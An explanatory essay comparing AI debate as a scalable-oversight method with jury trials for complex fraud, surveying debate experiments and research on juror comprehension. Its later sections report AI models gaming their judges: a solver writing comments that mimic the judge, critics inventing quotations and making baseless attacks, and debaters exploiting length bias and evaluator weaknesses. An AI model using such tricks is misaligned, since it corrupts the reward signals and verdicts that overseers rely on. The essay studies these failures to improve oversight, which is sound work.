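# What complex fraud trials show about AI debates judged by non-experts

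## What do a complex fraud trial and an AI debate have in common?

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model.

Criminal courts have long used a process similar to AI debate. In a serious fraud trial, jurors with no financial training hear lawyers and accountants contradict each other about technical evidence, then reach a verdict. People have doubted for decades whether jurors can manage this, according to *Should lone judges replace juries in complex fraud trials?* (2025), an article from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW. How much the designers of AI debate can learn from the courts depends on how closely the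 two settings match.

### How an AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

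The judge works from plain instructions, for instance that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters have not covered every consideration, such as beaches and prices. But if both are strong, each has chosen the best line of attack it could find, so one short exchange is evidence about how all the other possible exchanges would have gone.

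The proposal rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a debater who lies should expect to lose to a competent opponent, and training should push both debaters towards honesty. Otherwise, training pushes them towards whatever convinces the judge. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

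The claim is easy to believe for some questions. Irving and colleagues give an example about counting prime numbers, and the same method works on a company's ledger. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a million invoices. The judge cannot add them all up, but can ask that debater for the total of each half. If the two totals add up to the false one, at least one of them must be false too, and the opponent says which. The judge then asks for the totals of that half's two halves, and so on. After twenty rounds a single invoice is left, so the judge only has to add pairs of numbers and read one document.

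Irving and colleagues generalize the idea using complexity theory, the study of how much computing work different problems need. They replace the judge with a simple algorithm $H$, whose running time grows only as a power of the length of the question $q$. Alone, $H(q)$ can answer the class of problems called P. If an AI system proposes an answer $x$ and $H$ only has to check it, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ is true", which is the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any objection $y$, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $H(q,x,y)$ is true". With many alternating rounds, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge applies $H$ without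 error. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, and real judges vary more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the benefit of debate depended on who was judging.

The verdict matters mostly as a training signal. In the original proposal, a model debates a copy of itself, much as the strongest Go programs learned by playing themselves, and the judge's decisions supply the reward. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of rewards for a model stronger than its judge.

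### Who does what in a fraud trial

In an English Crown Court, the prosecution presents its evidence first, and the defence can question each prosecution witness. The defence may then call its own witnesses. The government's guide to the *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025 and Criminal Practice Directions 2023* explains that it does not have to, because the prosecution must prove guilt. The trial judge's job is "to see that the trial is fair to everyone", according to the foreword to Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2021). Twelve jurors decide what happened and apply the law to it. Open University's *Myths in law* explains that they are called "lay people" because they are members of the public whom the court picks at random from the electoral register. American jury trials divide these roles in much the same way.

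Witnesses may normally testify only about what they know, not what they think, but expert witnesses may give opinions. Each side can call its own expert. According to CPS's guidance for prosecutors, *Expert Evidence*, an expert must give an objective opinion, the expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to the side that instructed them, and the jury may reject the expert's opinion. If two experts disagree and the court finds their evidence reliable enough to admit, the disagreement goes to the jury.

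No sharp line separates a complex fraud from an ordinary one. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), Sir Brian Leveson, the retired senior judge who led the Ministry of Justice's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, believes that masses of digital evidence and intricate financial arrangements lengthen trials and risk overwhelming jurors. A trial's length also changes how the court assembles its jury. Under the trial judges' manual, Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), potential jurors fill in a questionnaire about whether they can sit for months. If the court expects a trial to last more than four weeks, it may start with up to fourteen jurors, so that spares can replace anyone who drops out before the prosecution evidence begins. Jurors who drop out after that are not replaced, and the jury must never fall below nine.

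Jurors in a fraud trial need to understand the accounting, but the question they finally have to decide is usually about the defendant's honesty rather than anything technical. By the time a case reaches them, the two sides often agree about what the company paid, booked or signed, and argue about the defendant's state of mind. English jurors ask what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. American prosecutors typically have to prove an intent to defraud.

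### The warehouse case

In an invented case, a maker of industrial pumps books £10m of sales in December for pumps still in its warehouse at the end of the year. The sales lift its profit above the forecast it gave investors. Prosecutors charge the finance director with fraud. Their accountant says the rules did not permit the company to count these sales yet. The defence accountant says they did, because the customers had asked the company to store the pumps. Accounting rules do allow a company to count sales of goods it still holds but, roughly speaking, there must be a genuine reason for the goods to stay behind, and the company must have set them aside for the customer, ready to ship, with no right to sell them to anyone else.

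| | The warehouse trial | An AI debate on the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the finance director commit fraud? | Was the company entitled to book the £10m in December? |
| Answers | Guilty or not guilty | Yes or no |
| Who argues | Lawyers, with accountants as expert witnesses | Two AI systems, each both advocate and expert |
| Material | Contracts, emails, stock records | The same files, open to the debaters; the judge sees extracts |
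| Who decides | Twelve jurors | A judge, human or AI |
| Who keeps order | The trial judge | The rules of the protocol |
| What follows | Conviction or acquittal | A reward for one debater at the other's expense |

The extracts in the debate column come from Irving and colleagues, who let debaters reveal small parts of a source too large for the judge to read. This works only if debaters cannot fake what they reveal. Many experiments go further and hide the source from the judge entirely. This set-up, called information asymmetry, stands in for the gap between an expert and a layperson.

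In a fraud trial, the barrister tries to win, within limits, while the expert accountant is there to help the court. An AI debater is both advocate and expert, so the judge never hears from anyone whose role is to be neutral. Debate does have some advantages over a trial. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with cross-examination, in which one debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate while the judge watches. A barrister can't return a witness to an earlier point in their testimony. Courts also prefer live spoken evidence, while AI debates usually reach the judge as text.

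The halving trick from the ledger would settle some of the warehouse case. If the accountants disagreed about how many pumps were in the building on 31 December, they could narrow the dispute to one shelf and send someone to look. No single check could settle whether the finance director was honest, which has to be inferred from emails, timing, who knew about the forecast and how the customers' requests came about. Irving and colleagues concede that debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgments require weighing several together. They suggest that a debater could summarize the evidence for the opponent to challenge, but they are unsure that this gives the right outcome in general.

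The case also shows why someone might doubt the founding claim. The accusation "They booked sales for goods that never left the building" is short and sounds damning. Answering it requires explaining the accounting rule and its conditions, then giving evidence on each one. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* makes this argument about public discussion, where simple false ideas often beat true ones that take a textbook to explain. A longer explanation also gives a dishonest opponent more to attack. One reader replied that long arguments deserve some suspicion, since each extra step could be wrong. That is fair as a general rule, but it does not help a finance director whose true defence is long.

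### Evidence law as a model for debate

Irving and colleagues themselves compared AI debate to legal argument, in which experts explain details to judges and juries with no knowledge of the field. They wrote that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, developed the comparison, arguing that courts are one of the few places where people debate for high stakes under strict limits on what they may say. Parliamentary and election debates also have high stakes, but they have fewer limits and are more theatrical.

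American evidence law, his main example, admits relevant evidence by default. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Most of the other rules are exceptions, many of which exist because fact-finders make mistakes. A trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict second-hand statements and the use of someone's character to suggest that they acted in keeping with it. In the warehouse case, American prosecutors could not ordinarily argue that the finance director probably falsified the sales because he had once falsified his expenses.

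O'Keefe saw two uses for these rules. Researchers could use them to learn what to watch for, because they record arguments that have caused trouble before human judges. Designers could also adopt the rules directly, either by training debaters not to make such arguments or by having a mediator remove them before the judge sees the debate.

A reader questioned whether the rules of evidence had evolved towards truth, since they might instead serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them could have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe agreed that the system has other aims but said it mostly pursues them outside evidence law. For example, time limits on bringing cases serve finality, and the criminal standard of proof reflects a preference for punishing too little over too much. He counted only a few exceptions within evidence law, such as the privilege that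 keeps a client's talks with a lawyer confidential, and noted that courts read these narrowly.

This answers the first half of the objection better than the second. Rules designed to help find the truth can still fail to do so. Courts have used evidence law for a long time, but they seldom find out which verdicts were wrong, so this long use is weaker evidence than it seems that the rules work. Research on jurors is needed to determine whether a given rule helps lay judges.

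### Where the comparison weakens

Researchers can rarely check a jury's verdict against a known answer. Nobody can look up whether a finance director was honest, and an acquittal may mean only that the jurors were not sure of guilt. Researchers who test AI debate can choose questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right, but those who study real juries mostly have to measure something else, such as how much the jurors understood or whether the trial judge agreed with them.

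A criminal trial also deliberately places the burden of proof on the prosecution. Jurors who think the finance director probably did it but are not sure must acquit, so a juror who is lost should favour the defence. The basic debate game has no such default. The judge picks the better side, and a judge who is lost can only guess. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question cannot be settled, which would allow something like a "not sure" verdict.

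Lawyers, unlike AI debaters, owe duties to the court. In England, the *Legal Services Act 2007* requires advocates to act with independence in the interests of justice, and that duty overrides conflicting obligations, including those to the client. Minnesota's *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* forbids lawyers to offer evidence they know to be false. English prosecutors must hand over material that could help the defence, and experts must tell the court if they change their minds, under the 2020 text of the rule on the *Expert's duty to the court*. In an AI debate, the main penalty for a misleading statement is that the opponent may expose it and the judge may count it against the debater. The original proposal lets debaters choose their answers, and even agree, so that nobody has to defend a falsehood, but experiments often drop that feature. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates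 with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the models had to argue for a wrong answer exactly half the time.

The most important difference may be how much practice the debaters get. A barrister might argue a few dozen long frauds in a career, before new jurors each time, and English jurors are not allowed to tell anyone how they reached their verdict. Developers can put an AI debater through thousands of debates and adjust it after every decision. Since human time is expensive, many of those decisions may come from a single model trained to predict what human judges would say, which makes the audience far more uniform than a series of juries. A barrister could hardly detect a trick that changed one verdict in fifty. Over 10,000 debates, it would change about 200 decisions, which could be enough for training to reinforce it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate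 as an amplifier because it extends the reasoning of a strong judge and magnifies the biases of a weak one. The same debates also train the opponent to expose the trick, but that only helps if the judge can follow the explanation.

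## How accurately do non-experts judge AI debates?

Experiments on AI debate usually ask the judge to choose between two answers, so guessing is right half the time. Because an accuracy figure means little on its own, most experiments compare debate with two other conditions. In the first, the judge answers without help. In the second, called consultancy, a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. The consultant typically has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't just trust it.

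### Early results

In 2022, an early experiment by Parrish and colleagues gave people hard comprehension questions about long texts, along with short arguments for the competing answers. One or two turns of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate, according to the history of the field in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters were strong humans, but not when they were GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies, where one person argued unopposed, to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, something an opponent can expose.

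*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that debates between large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, helped non-expert judges answer questions more accurately. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each debate lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy (in which a single AI argues for one answer) and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

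When a debater quoted the story, a program searched the text for those exact words and marked the quotation as verified if it found them. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. This check easily exposes invented quotations, whatever the judge's skill, but it can't show that a genuine quotation is misleading, so the opponent still has to do that. In the warehouse case, the program could confirm that a customer wrote "please hold our pumps until March", but not whether the finance director had asked the customer to write it.

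Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would find most persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. That fits the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when one side can quote the text that exposes the lie.

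These results are hard to apply to a courtroom because the text was hidden from the judges. They show that debate can get facts to a judge who lacks them, but jurors in a fraud trial often have the contracts and stock records in front of them and struggle to work out what they mean. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. According to Carro and colleagues' summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate offered little advantage over letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

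### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate works on people who have already made up their minds. Its 68 participants had firm views on COVID-19, half in line with mainstream science and half sceptical of it. They judged factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, whom they could question, and then answered again. The task took about 11 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the AI roles.

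Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The average drop with consultancy was small, but when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of judges who started out right were still right at the end. Among judges with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5%. Those same judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of all consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges improved under both methods, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them could be due to chance.

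Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser. They would have scored better in the consultancies by saying "50%" every time.

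Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and gave each only one session, so nothing could carry over from one debate to the next. They picked ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about and wrote ten narrower questions on each. Every question offers a true statement and a false one, and each statement fits a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe the false statement that the United States spent the 1970s researching supersonic passenger flight and then gave up, when in fact it banned such flights.

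Participants first chose between the two broad beliefs, then between the two narrow statements, and rated their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and in each round neither saw the other's argument before writing its own. Participants then chose again. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half of the people in each condition started with the wrong broad belief.

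Most of the 507 participants took part in variants of this design, many of them in groups. The basic comparison is between 92 people who judged a debate on their own and 80 who questioned a consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the consultant. But average confidence rose more with the consultant, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than with debate, from 58 to 68.

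Starting accuracy was 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, so some of the gain could come from people who came to doubt a wrong answer and then guessed. The switches suggest that this doesn't explain the whole gain. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If everyone had been equally likely to switch, whatever their first answer, only 13 or 14 of those 23 switches would have been to the right answer.

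Still, a score of 57.6% in a group of 92 is low enough to be compatible with tossing a coin. People who began with the wrong broad belief were right only 44% of the time afterwards, up from 20%. The final scores for debate and consultancy are 9 points apart, but the groups are too small to reliably distinguish that difference from zero. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence that debate beats consultancy for human judges because it had more sessions, 448 of each kind.

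Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the first question before the debate. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, people learned something about the topic and were not just picking the better speaker.

Judges' confidence after a debate also gave some indication of whether they were right. Of everyone who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more. A developer who uses debate to produce training rewards could therefore discard the unsure verdicts. However, raising the threshold to 85 leaves little more than a quarter of the judgments and improves accuracy by only another point.

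### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. This table gives the accuracy of six of these judges when the researchers simply asked them for an answer before and after the debate.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
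| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges had little room to improve because they had probably seen the facts during training. To match the human experiment more closely, the researchers told the models to hold a broad belief, right or wrong. Debate then helped some of them, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the belief it had been given. When that belief was wrong, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after.

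Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. Their human results only partly fit this, since the people with wrong beliefs gained the most. AI judges can also match people. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as the human participants did, and it reached 78.5% accuracy when its instructions gave it a participant's background and opinions.

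*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes more specifically when debate helps an AI judge. In its experiments, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic first says whether it agrees with the solution. The judge sees the whole problem, and no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. This makes consultancy harder for debate to beat than usual, because the consultant is trying to give the correct answer.

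The researchers tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. They averaged the judge's scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge that accepted everything would score badly. Debate raised this average by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for an error.

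In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairings also checked solutions far less often after receiving a critique, and summarized the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. A juror makes the same mistake by noting that the defence accountant disagrees without evaluating the objection.

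Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the stronger judges also tended to be the ones that checked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, have since added a mathematics task and say that debate helps only if the judge has a minimum level of ability. They had also found that one independent critique accounted for nearly all of the benefit and that a second round of speeches made no measurable difference.

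Weak judges may do better if the two AI systems try to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Weak AI judges found the right answer 49.2% of the time after a debate, and 57.0% after reading each model's case with no exchange between them. When the models instead looked for the point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

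But the models reached agreement in at least 96% of these cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. The judge therefore added very little, and accuracy was no better than the 64.6% that the stronger model of each pair achieved alone. Cooperation also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer, which is what oversight is supposed to establish. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

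### What changes when debaters train to win

The original proposal called for training debaters on judges' decisions, but nearly all the debaters so far were only given instructions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from such training, after a 2023 attempt found no significant gain.

Without an opponent, a model can quickly learn to win a judge's approval without getting better at the task, which is called judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using the approval of an AI judge as the reward. The judge did not have the correct answers. In one pairing, the share of solutions to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The errors in accepted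 solutions can be simple. One solution was correct until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

In Wang's experiments, better judges were fooled less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings. It remained unclear whether how far the judge lags behind the model in training also matters.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. A model from Google's Gemini family writes solutions to hard competition-style mathematics problems. A second copy of the model, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that does not change during training, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If the solver gets a share $r$ of the votes, its reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. In the comparison runs, which are the "RLAIF" (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) of the paper's title, the judge sees only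 the solution. The researchers withheld the correct answers from the models and used them only to measure what was happening.

In the runs without a critic, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. The solver learned to write comments that read as if the judge had written them. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

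With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the correct answers for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. After the peak, accuracy stayed high in the debates but fell in the runs without a critic. This matters more than the 2-point gain because someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

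These results all depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers then penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The game stayed balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and started using bold type. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to hack the judge unless designers restrain them in some similar way.

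They acknowledge that a critic with 150 words can't explain a subtle error properly. This is a serious problem for a fraud case. In the warehouse case, 150 words would be plenty for the accusation but too few for the finance director's defence.

The researchers also tried a much weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under 50 words. It was easier to hack, but letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved without a reply. In these exchanges, critics made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and solvers replied with their own accusations in capitals. An automatic check like the one in the story experiments would catch the invented quotations but would not stop solvers from writing in capitals.

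Another of their tests bears on the claim that truth has the advantage. The researchers trained the critic alone, this time with access to the correct answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but when it was trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

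In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues also found that their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to make harsh, baseless attacks, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Judge hacking got worse during debate training, whereas the Gemini team had found less of it.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could solve most of the problems in their study before training, and the solutions were also easy to judge. Wells and colleagues then limited the model's private reasoning, which Kenton and colleagues see as artificially creating room for improvement. Easy problems may produce bad critics because, when most solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors seldom earns a reward. Most of the available reward then comes from getting correct solutions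 rejected. On harder problems there are more real mistakes to find.

Word limits probably matter as well. The Gemini runs without limits also ended with a critic that beat the judge, so the two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the critic earned more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not it was correct, and the critic learned through training how to get solutions rejected. How well any particular restraint, such as a word limit, prevents this is still an open question. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied another version of debate, one with theoretical guarantees, and found that training led the debaters to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses or to stop conveying information at all.

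It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In the Gemini team's preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. But the team also cites Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the most successful. They found that a critic helped, though optimizing it added little.

### Longer disputes

All of these debates were short. The longest transcripts people judged in the story experiments would fill about two pages, and the 2026 debates ran to 600 words, so a judge could read either twice before answering. Jurors in a long fraud trial may have to connect an email they saw in the first week with a stock record they see in the tenth. Nobody has tested whether debate keeps its advantage over consultancy when judges have to connect evidence presented weeks apart.

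These debates also involved far less evidence than a realistic dispute would. Each story question was based on one text of about 5,000 words, and a debater could settle it by quoting the right passage. With thousands of documents, both sides can find genuine quotations that support them. The judge then has to decide which quotations are typical and what is missing, and checking their exact wording doesn't help with either. A flaw may also be harder to find in a long argument than in a short one, even for an honest opponent.

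Another gap in the evidence is how well people judge disputes over numbers. The experiments on mathematics and code used AI judges, and a program could check the answer to each problem. The human judges assessed stories, health claims and facts about technology. None had to follow two accountants through the same stock records and decide whose treatment of the figures was right.

None of these human judges faced a debater that had been trained on judges' decisions. The closest case is the story experiments, where a program chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Everything known about trained debaters comes from experiments with AI judges. Jurors may or may not share those judges' weaknesses, such as a tendency to favor long critiques.

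## How well do jurors follow complex financial evidence?

A verdict is poor evidence of how well a jury followed the case. Jurors give no reasons, and with only two possible outcomes, a jury that understood little could still reach the right one. Researchers have therefore tried to measure understanding directly, with results that seem to conflict. In one experiment, few people could recall or understand the crucial details of a fraud trial after hearing 90 minutes of it. Yet jurors who sat through 21 months of another fraud trial could still discuss the evidence five months after it ended.

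### How researchers study juries

The law often prevents researchers from simply asking jurors how well they followed the evidence. In England, it is an offence for a researcher to ask about a jury's deliberations. In *Juries in Criminal Trials Part Two*, Young, Cameron and Tinsley (1999) wrote that such restrictions had severely limited research on juries, and that the few studies of real jurors came mainly from the United States. For their own study in New Zealand, they needed the trial judge's consent in every case. They also identified each trial by a code number, and an advisory committee could veto their questions.

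Jurors who are free to talk may still be wrong about how much they understood. Someone who has misunderstood an accounting rule usually doesn't know it, and few people like to admit that they were confused while deciding whether to convict a defendant. Asking jurors to explain the charges or the evidence is a more reliable test, but by the time researchers reach them, they may have forgotten things they understood during the trial.

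Mock juries avoid the legal problem, and researchers can test them immediately and give different groups different versions of the same evidence. However, the participants typically hear only a few hours of material, and their verdicts don't affect a real defendant.

With every method, it is also hard to tell whether a juror failed to understand something because they were incapable of following it or because the lawyer explained it badly. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Juries in Criminal Trials Part Two* (1999), the discussion paper that accompanied the New Zealand study, describes this difficulty. AI debate has the same problem, because a wrong verdict could be the fault of the judge or of the honest debater.

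### Ninety minutes of a fraud trial

The most pessimistic evidence comes from an experiment for the Roskill Committee, a British government inquiry that in 1986 proposed replacing juries in complex fraud cases with a specialist tribunal. In *Difficulties with comprehension, memory and concentration in listening to complex information*, the psychologists Logie, Duncan and Baddeley (1986) had people listen to a 90-minute extract from a real trial and measured what they remembered and how often their concentration lapsed.

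Few listeners showed adequate recall or understanding of the crucial details. Their concentration lapsed often, and the lapses became more frequent over the first 20 minutes before levelling off. Rest breaks made no apparent difference to recall, understanding or concentration. English criminal courts normally sit for about four and a half hours a day, so if jurors follow the same pattern, they spend most of that time at the higher rate of lapses.

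Logie and colleagues warned against concluding that real jurors do as badly, since jurors would already know a lot about the case by the time they heard any particular 90 minutes of the trial. Someone who hears only an extract has to work out who the witnesses are and why a document matters while trying to remember the details. A juror in the third week of a trial already knows, for example, that the stock records matter because the accountants disagree about them. The researchers still expected lapses of memory and concentration in real trials, and thought frequent breaks were unlikely to help.

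That warning is less reassuring for AI debate, because the judges in debate experiments usually have no background in the case, much like the listeners in this experiment. Unlike the listeners, though, the judges have a short text they can reread.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

*Juror competence in serious frauds since Roskill* (Honess, Levi and Charman, 2003) describes a later experiment using the British fraud trial of Kevin Maxwell, a son of the newspaper publisher Robert Maxwell. He was tried over the use of pension fund assets, and the jury acquitted him in 1996 after about eight months. In the simulation, participants worked through tasks based on the trial and gave their own verdict on him.

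Honess and colleagues had no known right answer to check these verdicts against, so they analysed how participants reached them. They examined how participants reasoned about the prosecution and defence evidence, whether that reasoning went beyond the evidence in the trial, and how well participants had understood the evidence.

A juror can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the warehouse case, one juror might understand both accountants perfectly but convict on the belief that finance directors are generally greedy, which isn't part of the evidence. Another might stick closely to the evidence but wrongly believe that a company can never count a sale until the goods leave the building. Both would vote to convict, and someone who saw only their verdicts couldn't tell that they had made different mistakes.

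Honess and colleagues concluded that researchers can establish indicators of competent reasoning if they can interview people or have them answer questionnaires. This conclusion is about what can be measured and doesn't show whether jurors reason well. It also comes from a simulation, and the same people might reason differently after eight months in court.

### The Jubilee Line jury

In an unusual case, researchers were able to question jurors from a long fraud trial after it collapsed. In June 2003, six men went on trial in London over contracts to extend the London Underground's Jubilee Line. Prosecutors alleged that the two main defendants, who ran a surveying firm, had corrupted Underground staff to get confidential financial information and had used it to help their clients win work and claim extra payments. The trial collapsed in March 2005, after 21 months and more than £25m of public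 spending. According to HMCPSI's *Review of the Investigation and Criminal Proceedings Relating to the Jubilee Line* (2006), the official inquiry into the collapse, the interviews were lawful only because the jurors had not begun to deliberate.

Sally Lloyd-Bostock, a professor at Birmingham University, did the research with Cheryl Thomas. In August 2005, a lawyer who specialised in fraud questioned eight of the jurors about the case in a group session. Lloyd-Bostock then interviewed 11 of the original 12 individually, for one to three hours each.

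Lloyd-Bostock's *Report on Interviews with Jurors in the Jubilee Line Case* found that the jury as a group had a good understanding of the case as far as it had gone. The jurors at the group session had no notes or documents, but they remembered the different charges and what particular witnesses had said. Some understood why the defence had gone so laboriously through certain documents. They also knew that it was unclear what the prosecution had to prove on the second charge, and were waiting for the judge to explain it. They were right, since HMCPSI found that the prosecution had changed its position on that point several times.

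Some jurors understood the evidence better than others. Jurors consistently named the same four people as especially quick to grasp the evidence and the construction business, and these four helped the others. One juror said he understood less and relied on them. Three more were unsure whether they could follow everything. All the jurors said that discussing the evidence in the jury room, usually right after leaving court, had improved their understanding.

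The jurors complained more of boredom than of difficulty. They found the defence evidence especially tedious and repetitive, and said even some of the barristers seemed to be asleep during parts of it. One juror said that nothing was hard to understand, but that the amount of evidence would have been hard for anyone. The defence counted 46 files of documents. The story was harder to follow because witnesses appeared out of order and because the jurors had to keep track of which barrister represented which defendant. They had to ask for a map of the courtroom. But most did not think any of this had stopped them from following the evidence.

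Lloyd-Bostock was careful about what the interviews could establish. Jurors who say they understood may not have, and the delay and missing notes made it hard to test them fairly. The delay probably made the jurors look worse than they were, but other features of the research may have made them look better. Several were upset that newspapers had portrayed them as unable to understand or remember the evidence, so they had a reason to insist that they had coped. When eight people answer questions together, the result also depends heavily on whoever knows the most. And the jury never reached the hardest stage, when it would have had to apply the law to all the evidence and agree on a verdict.

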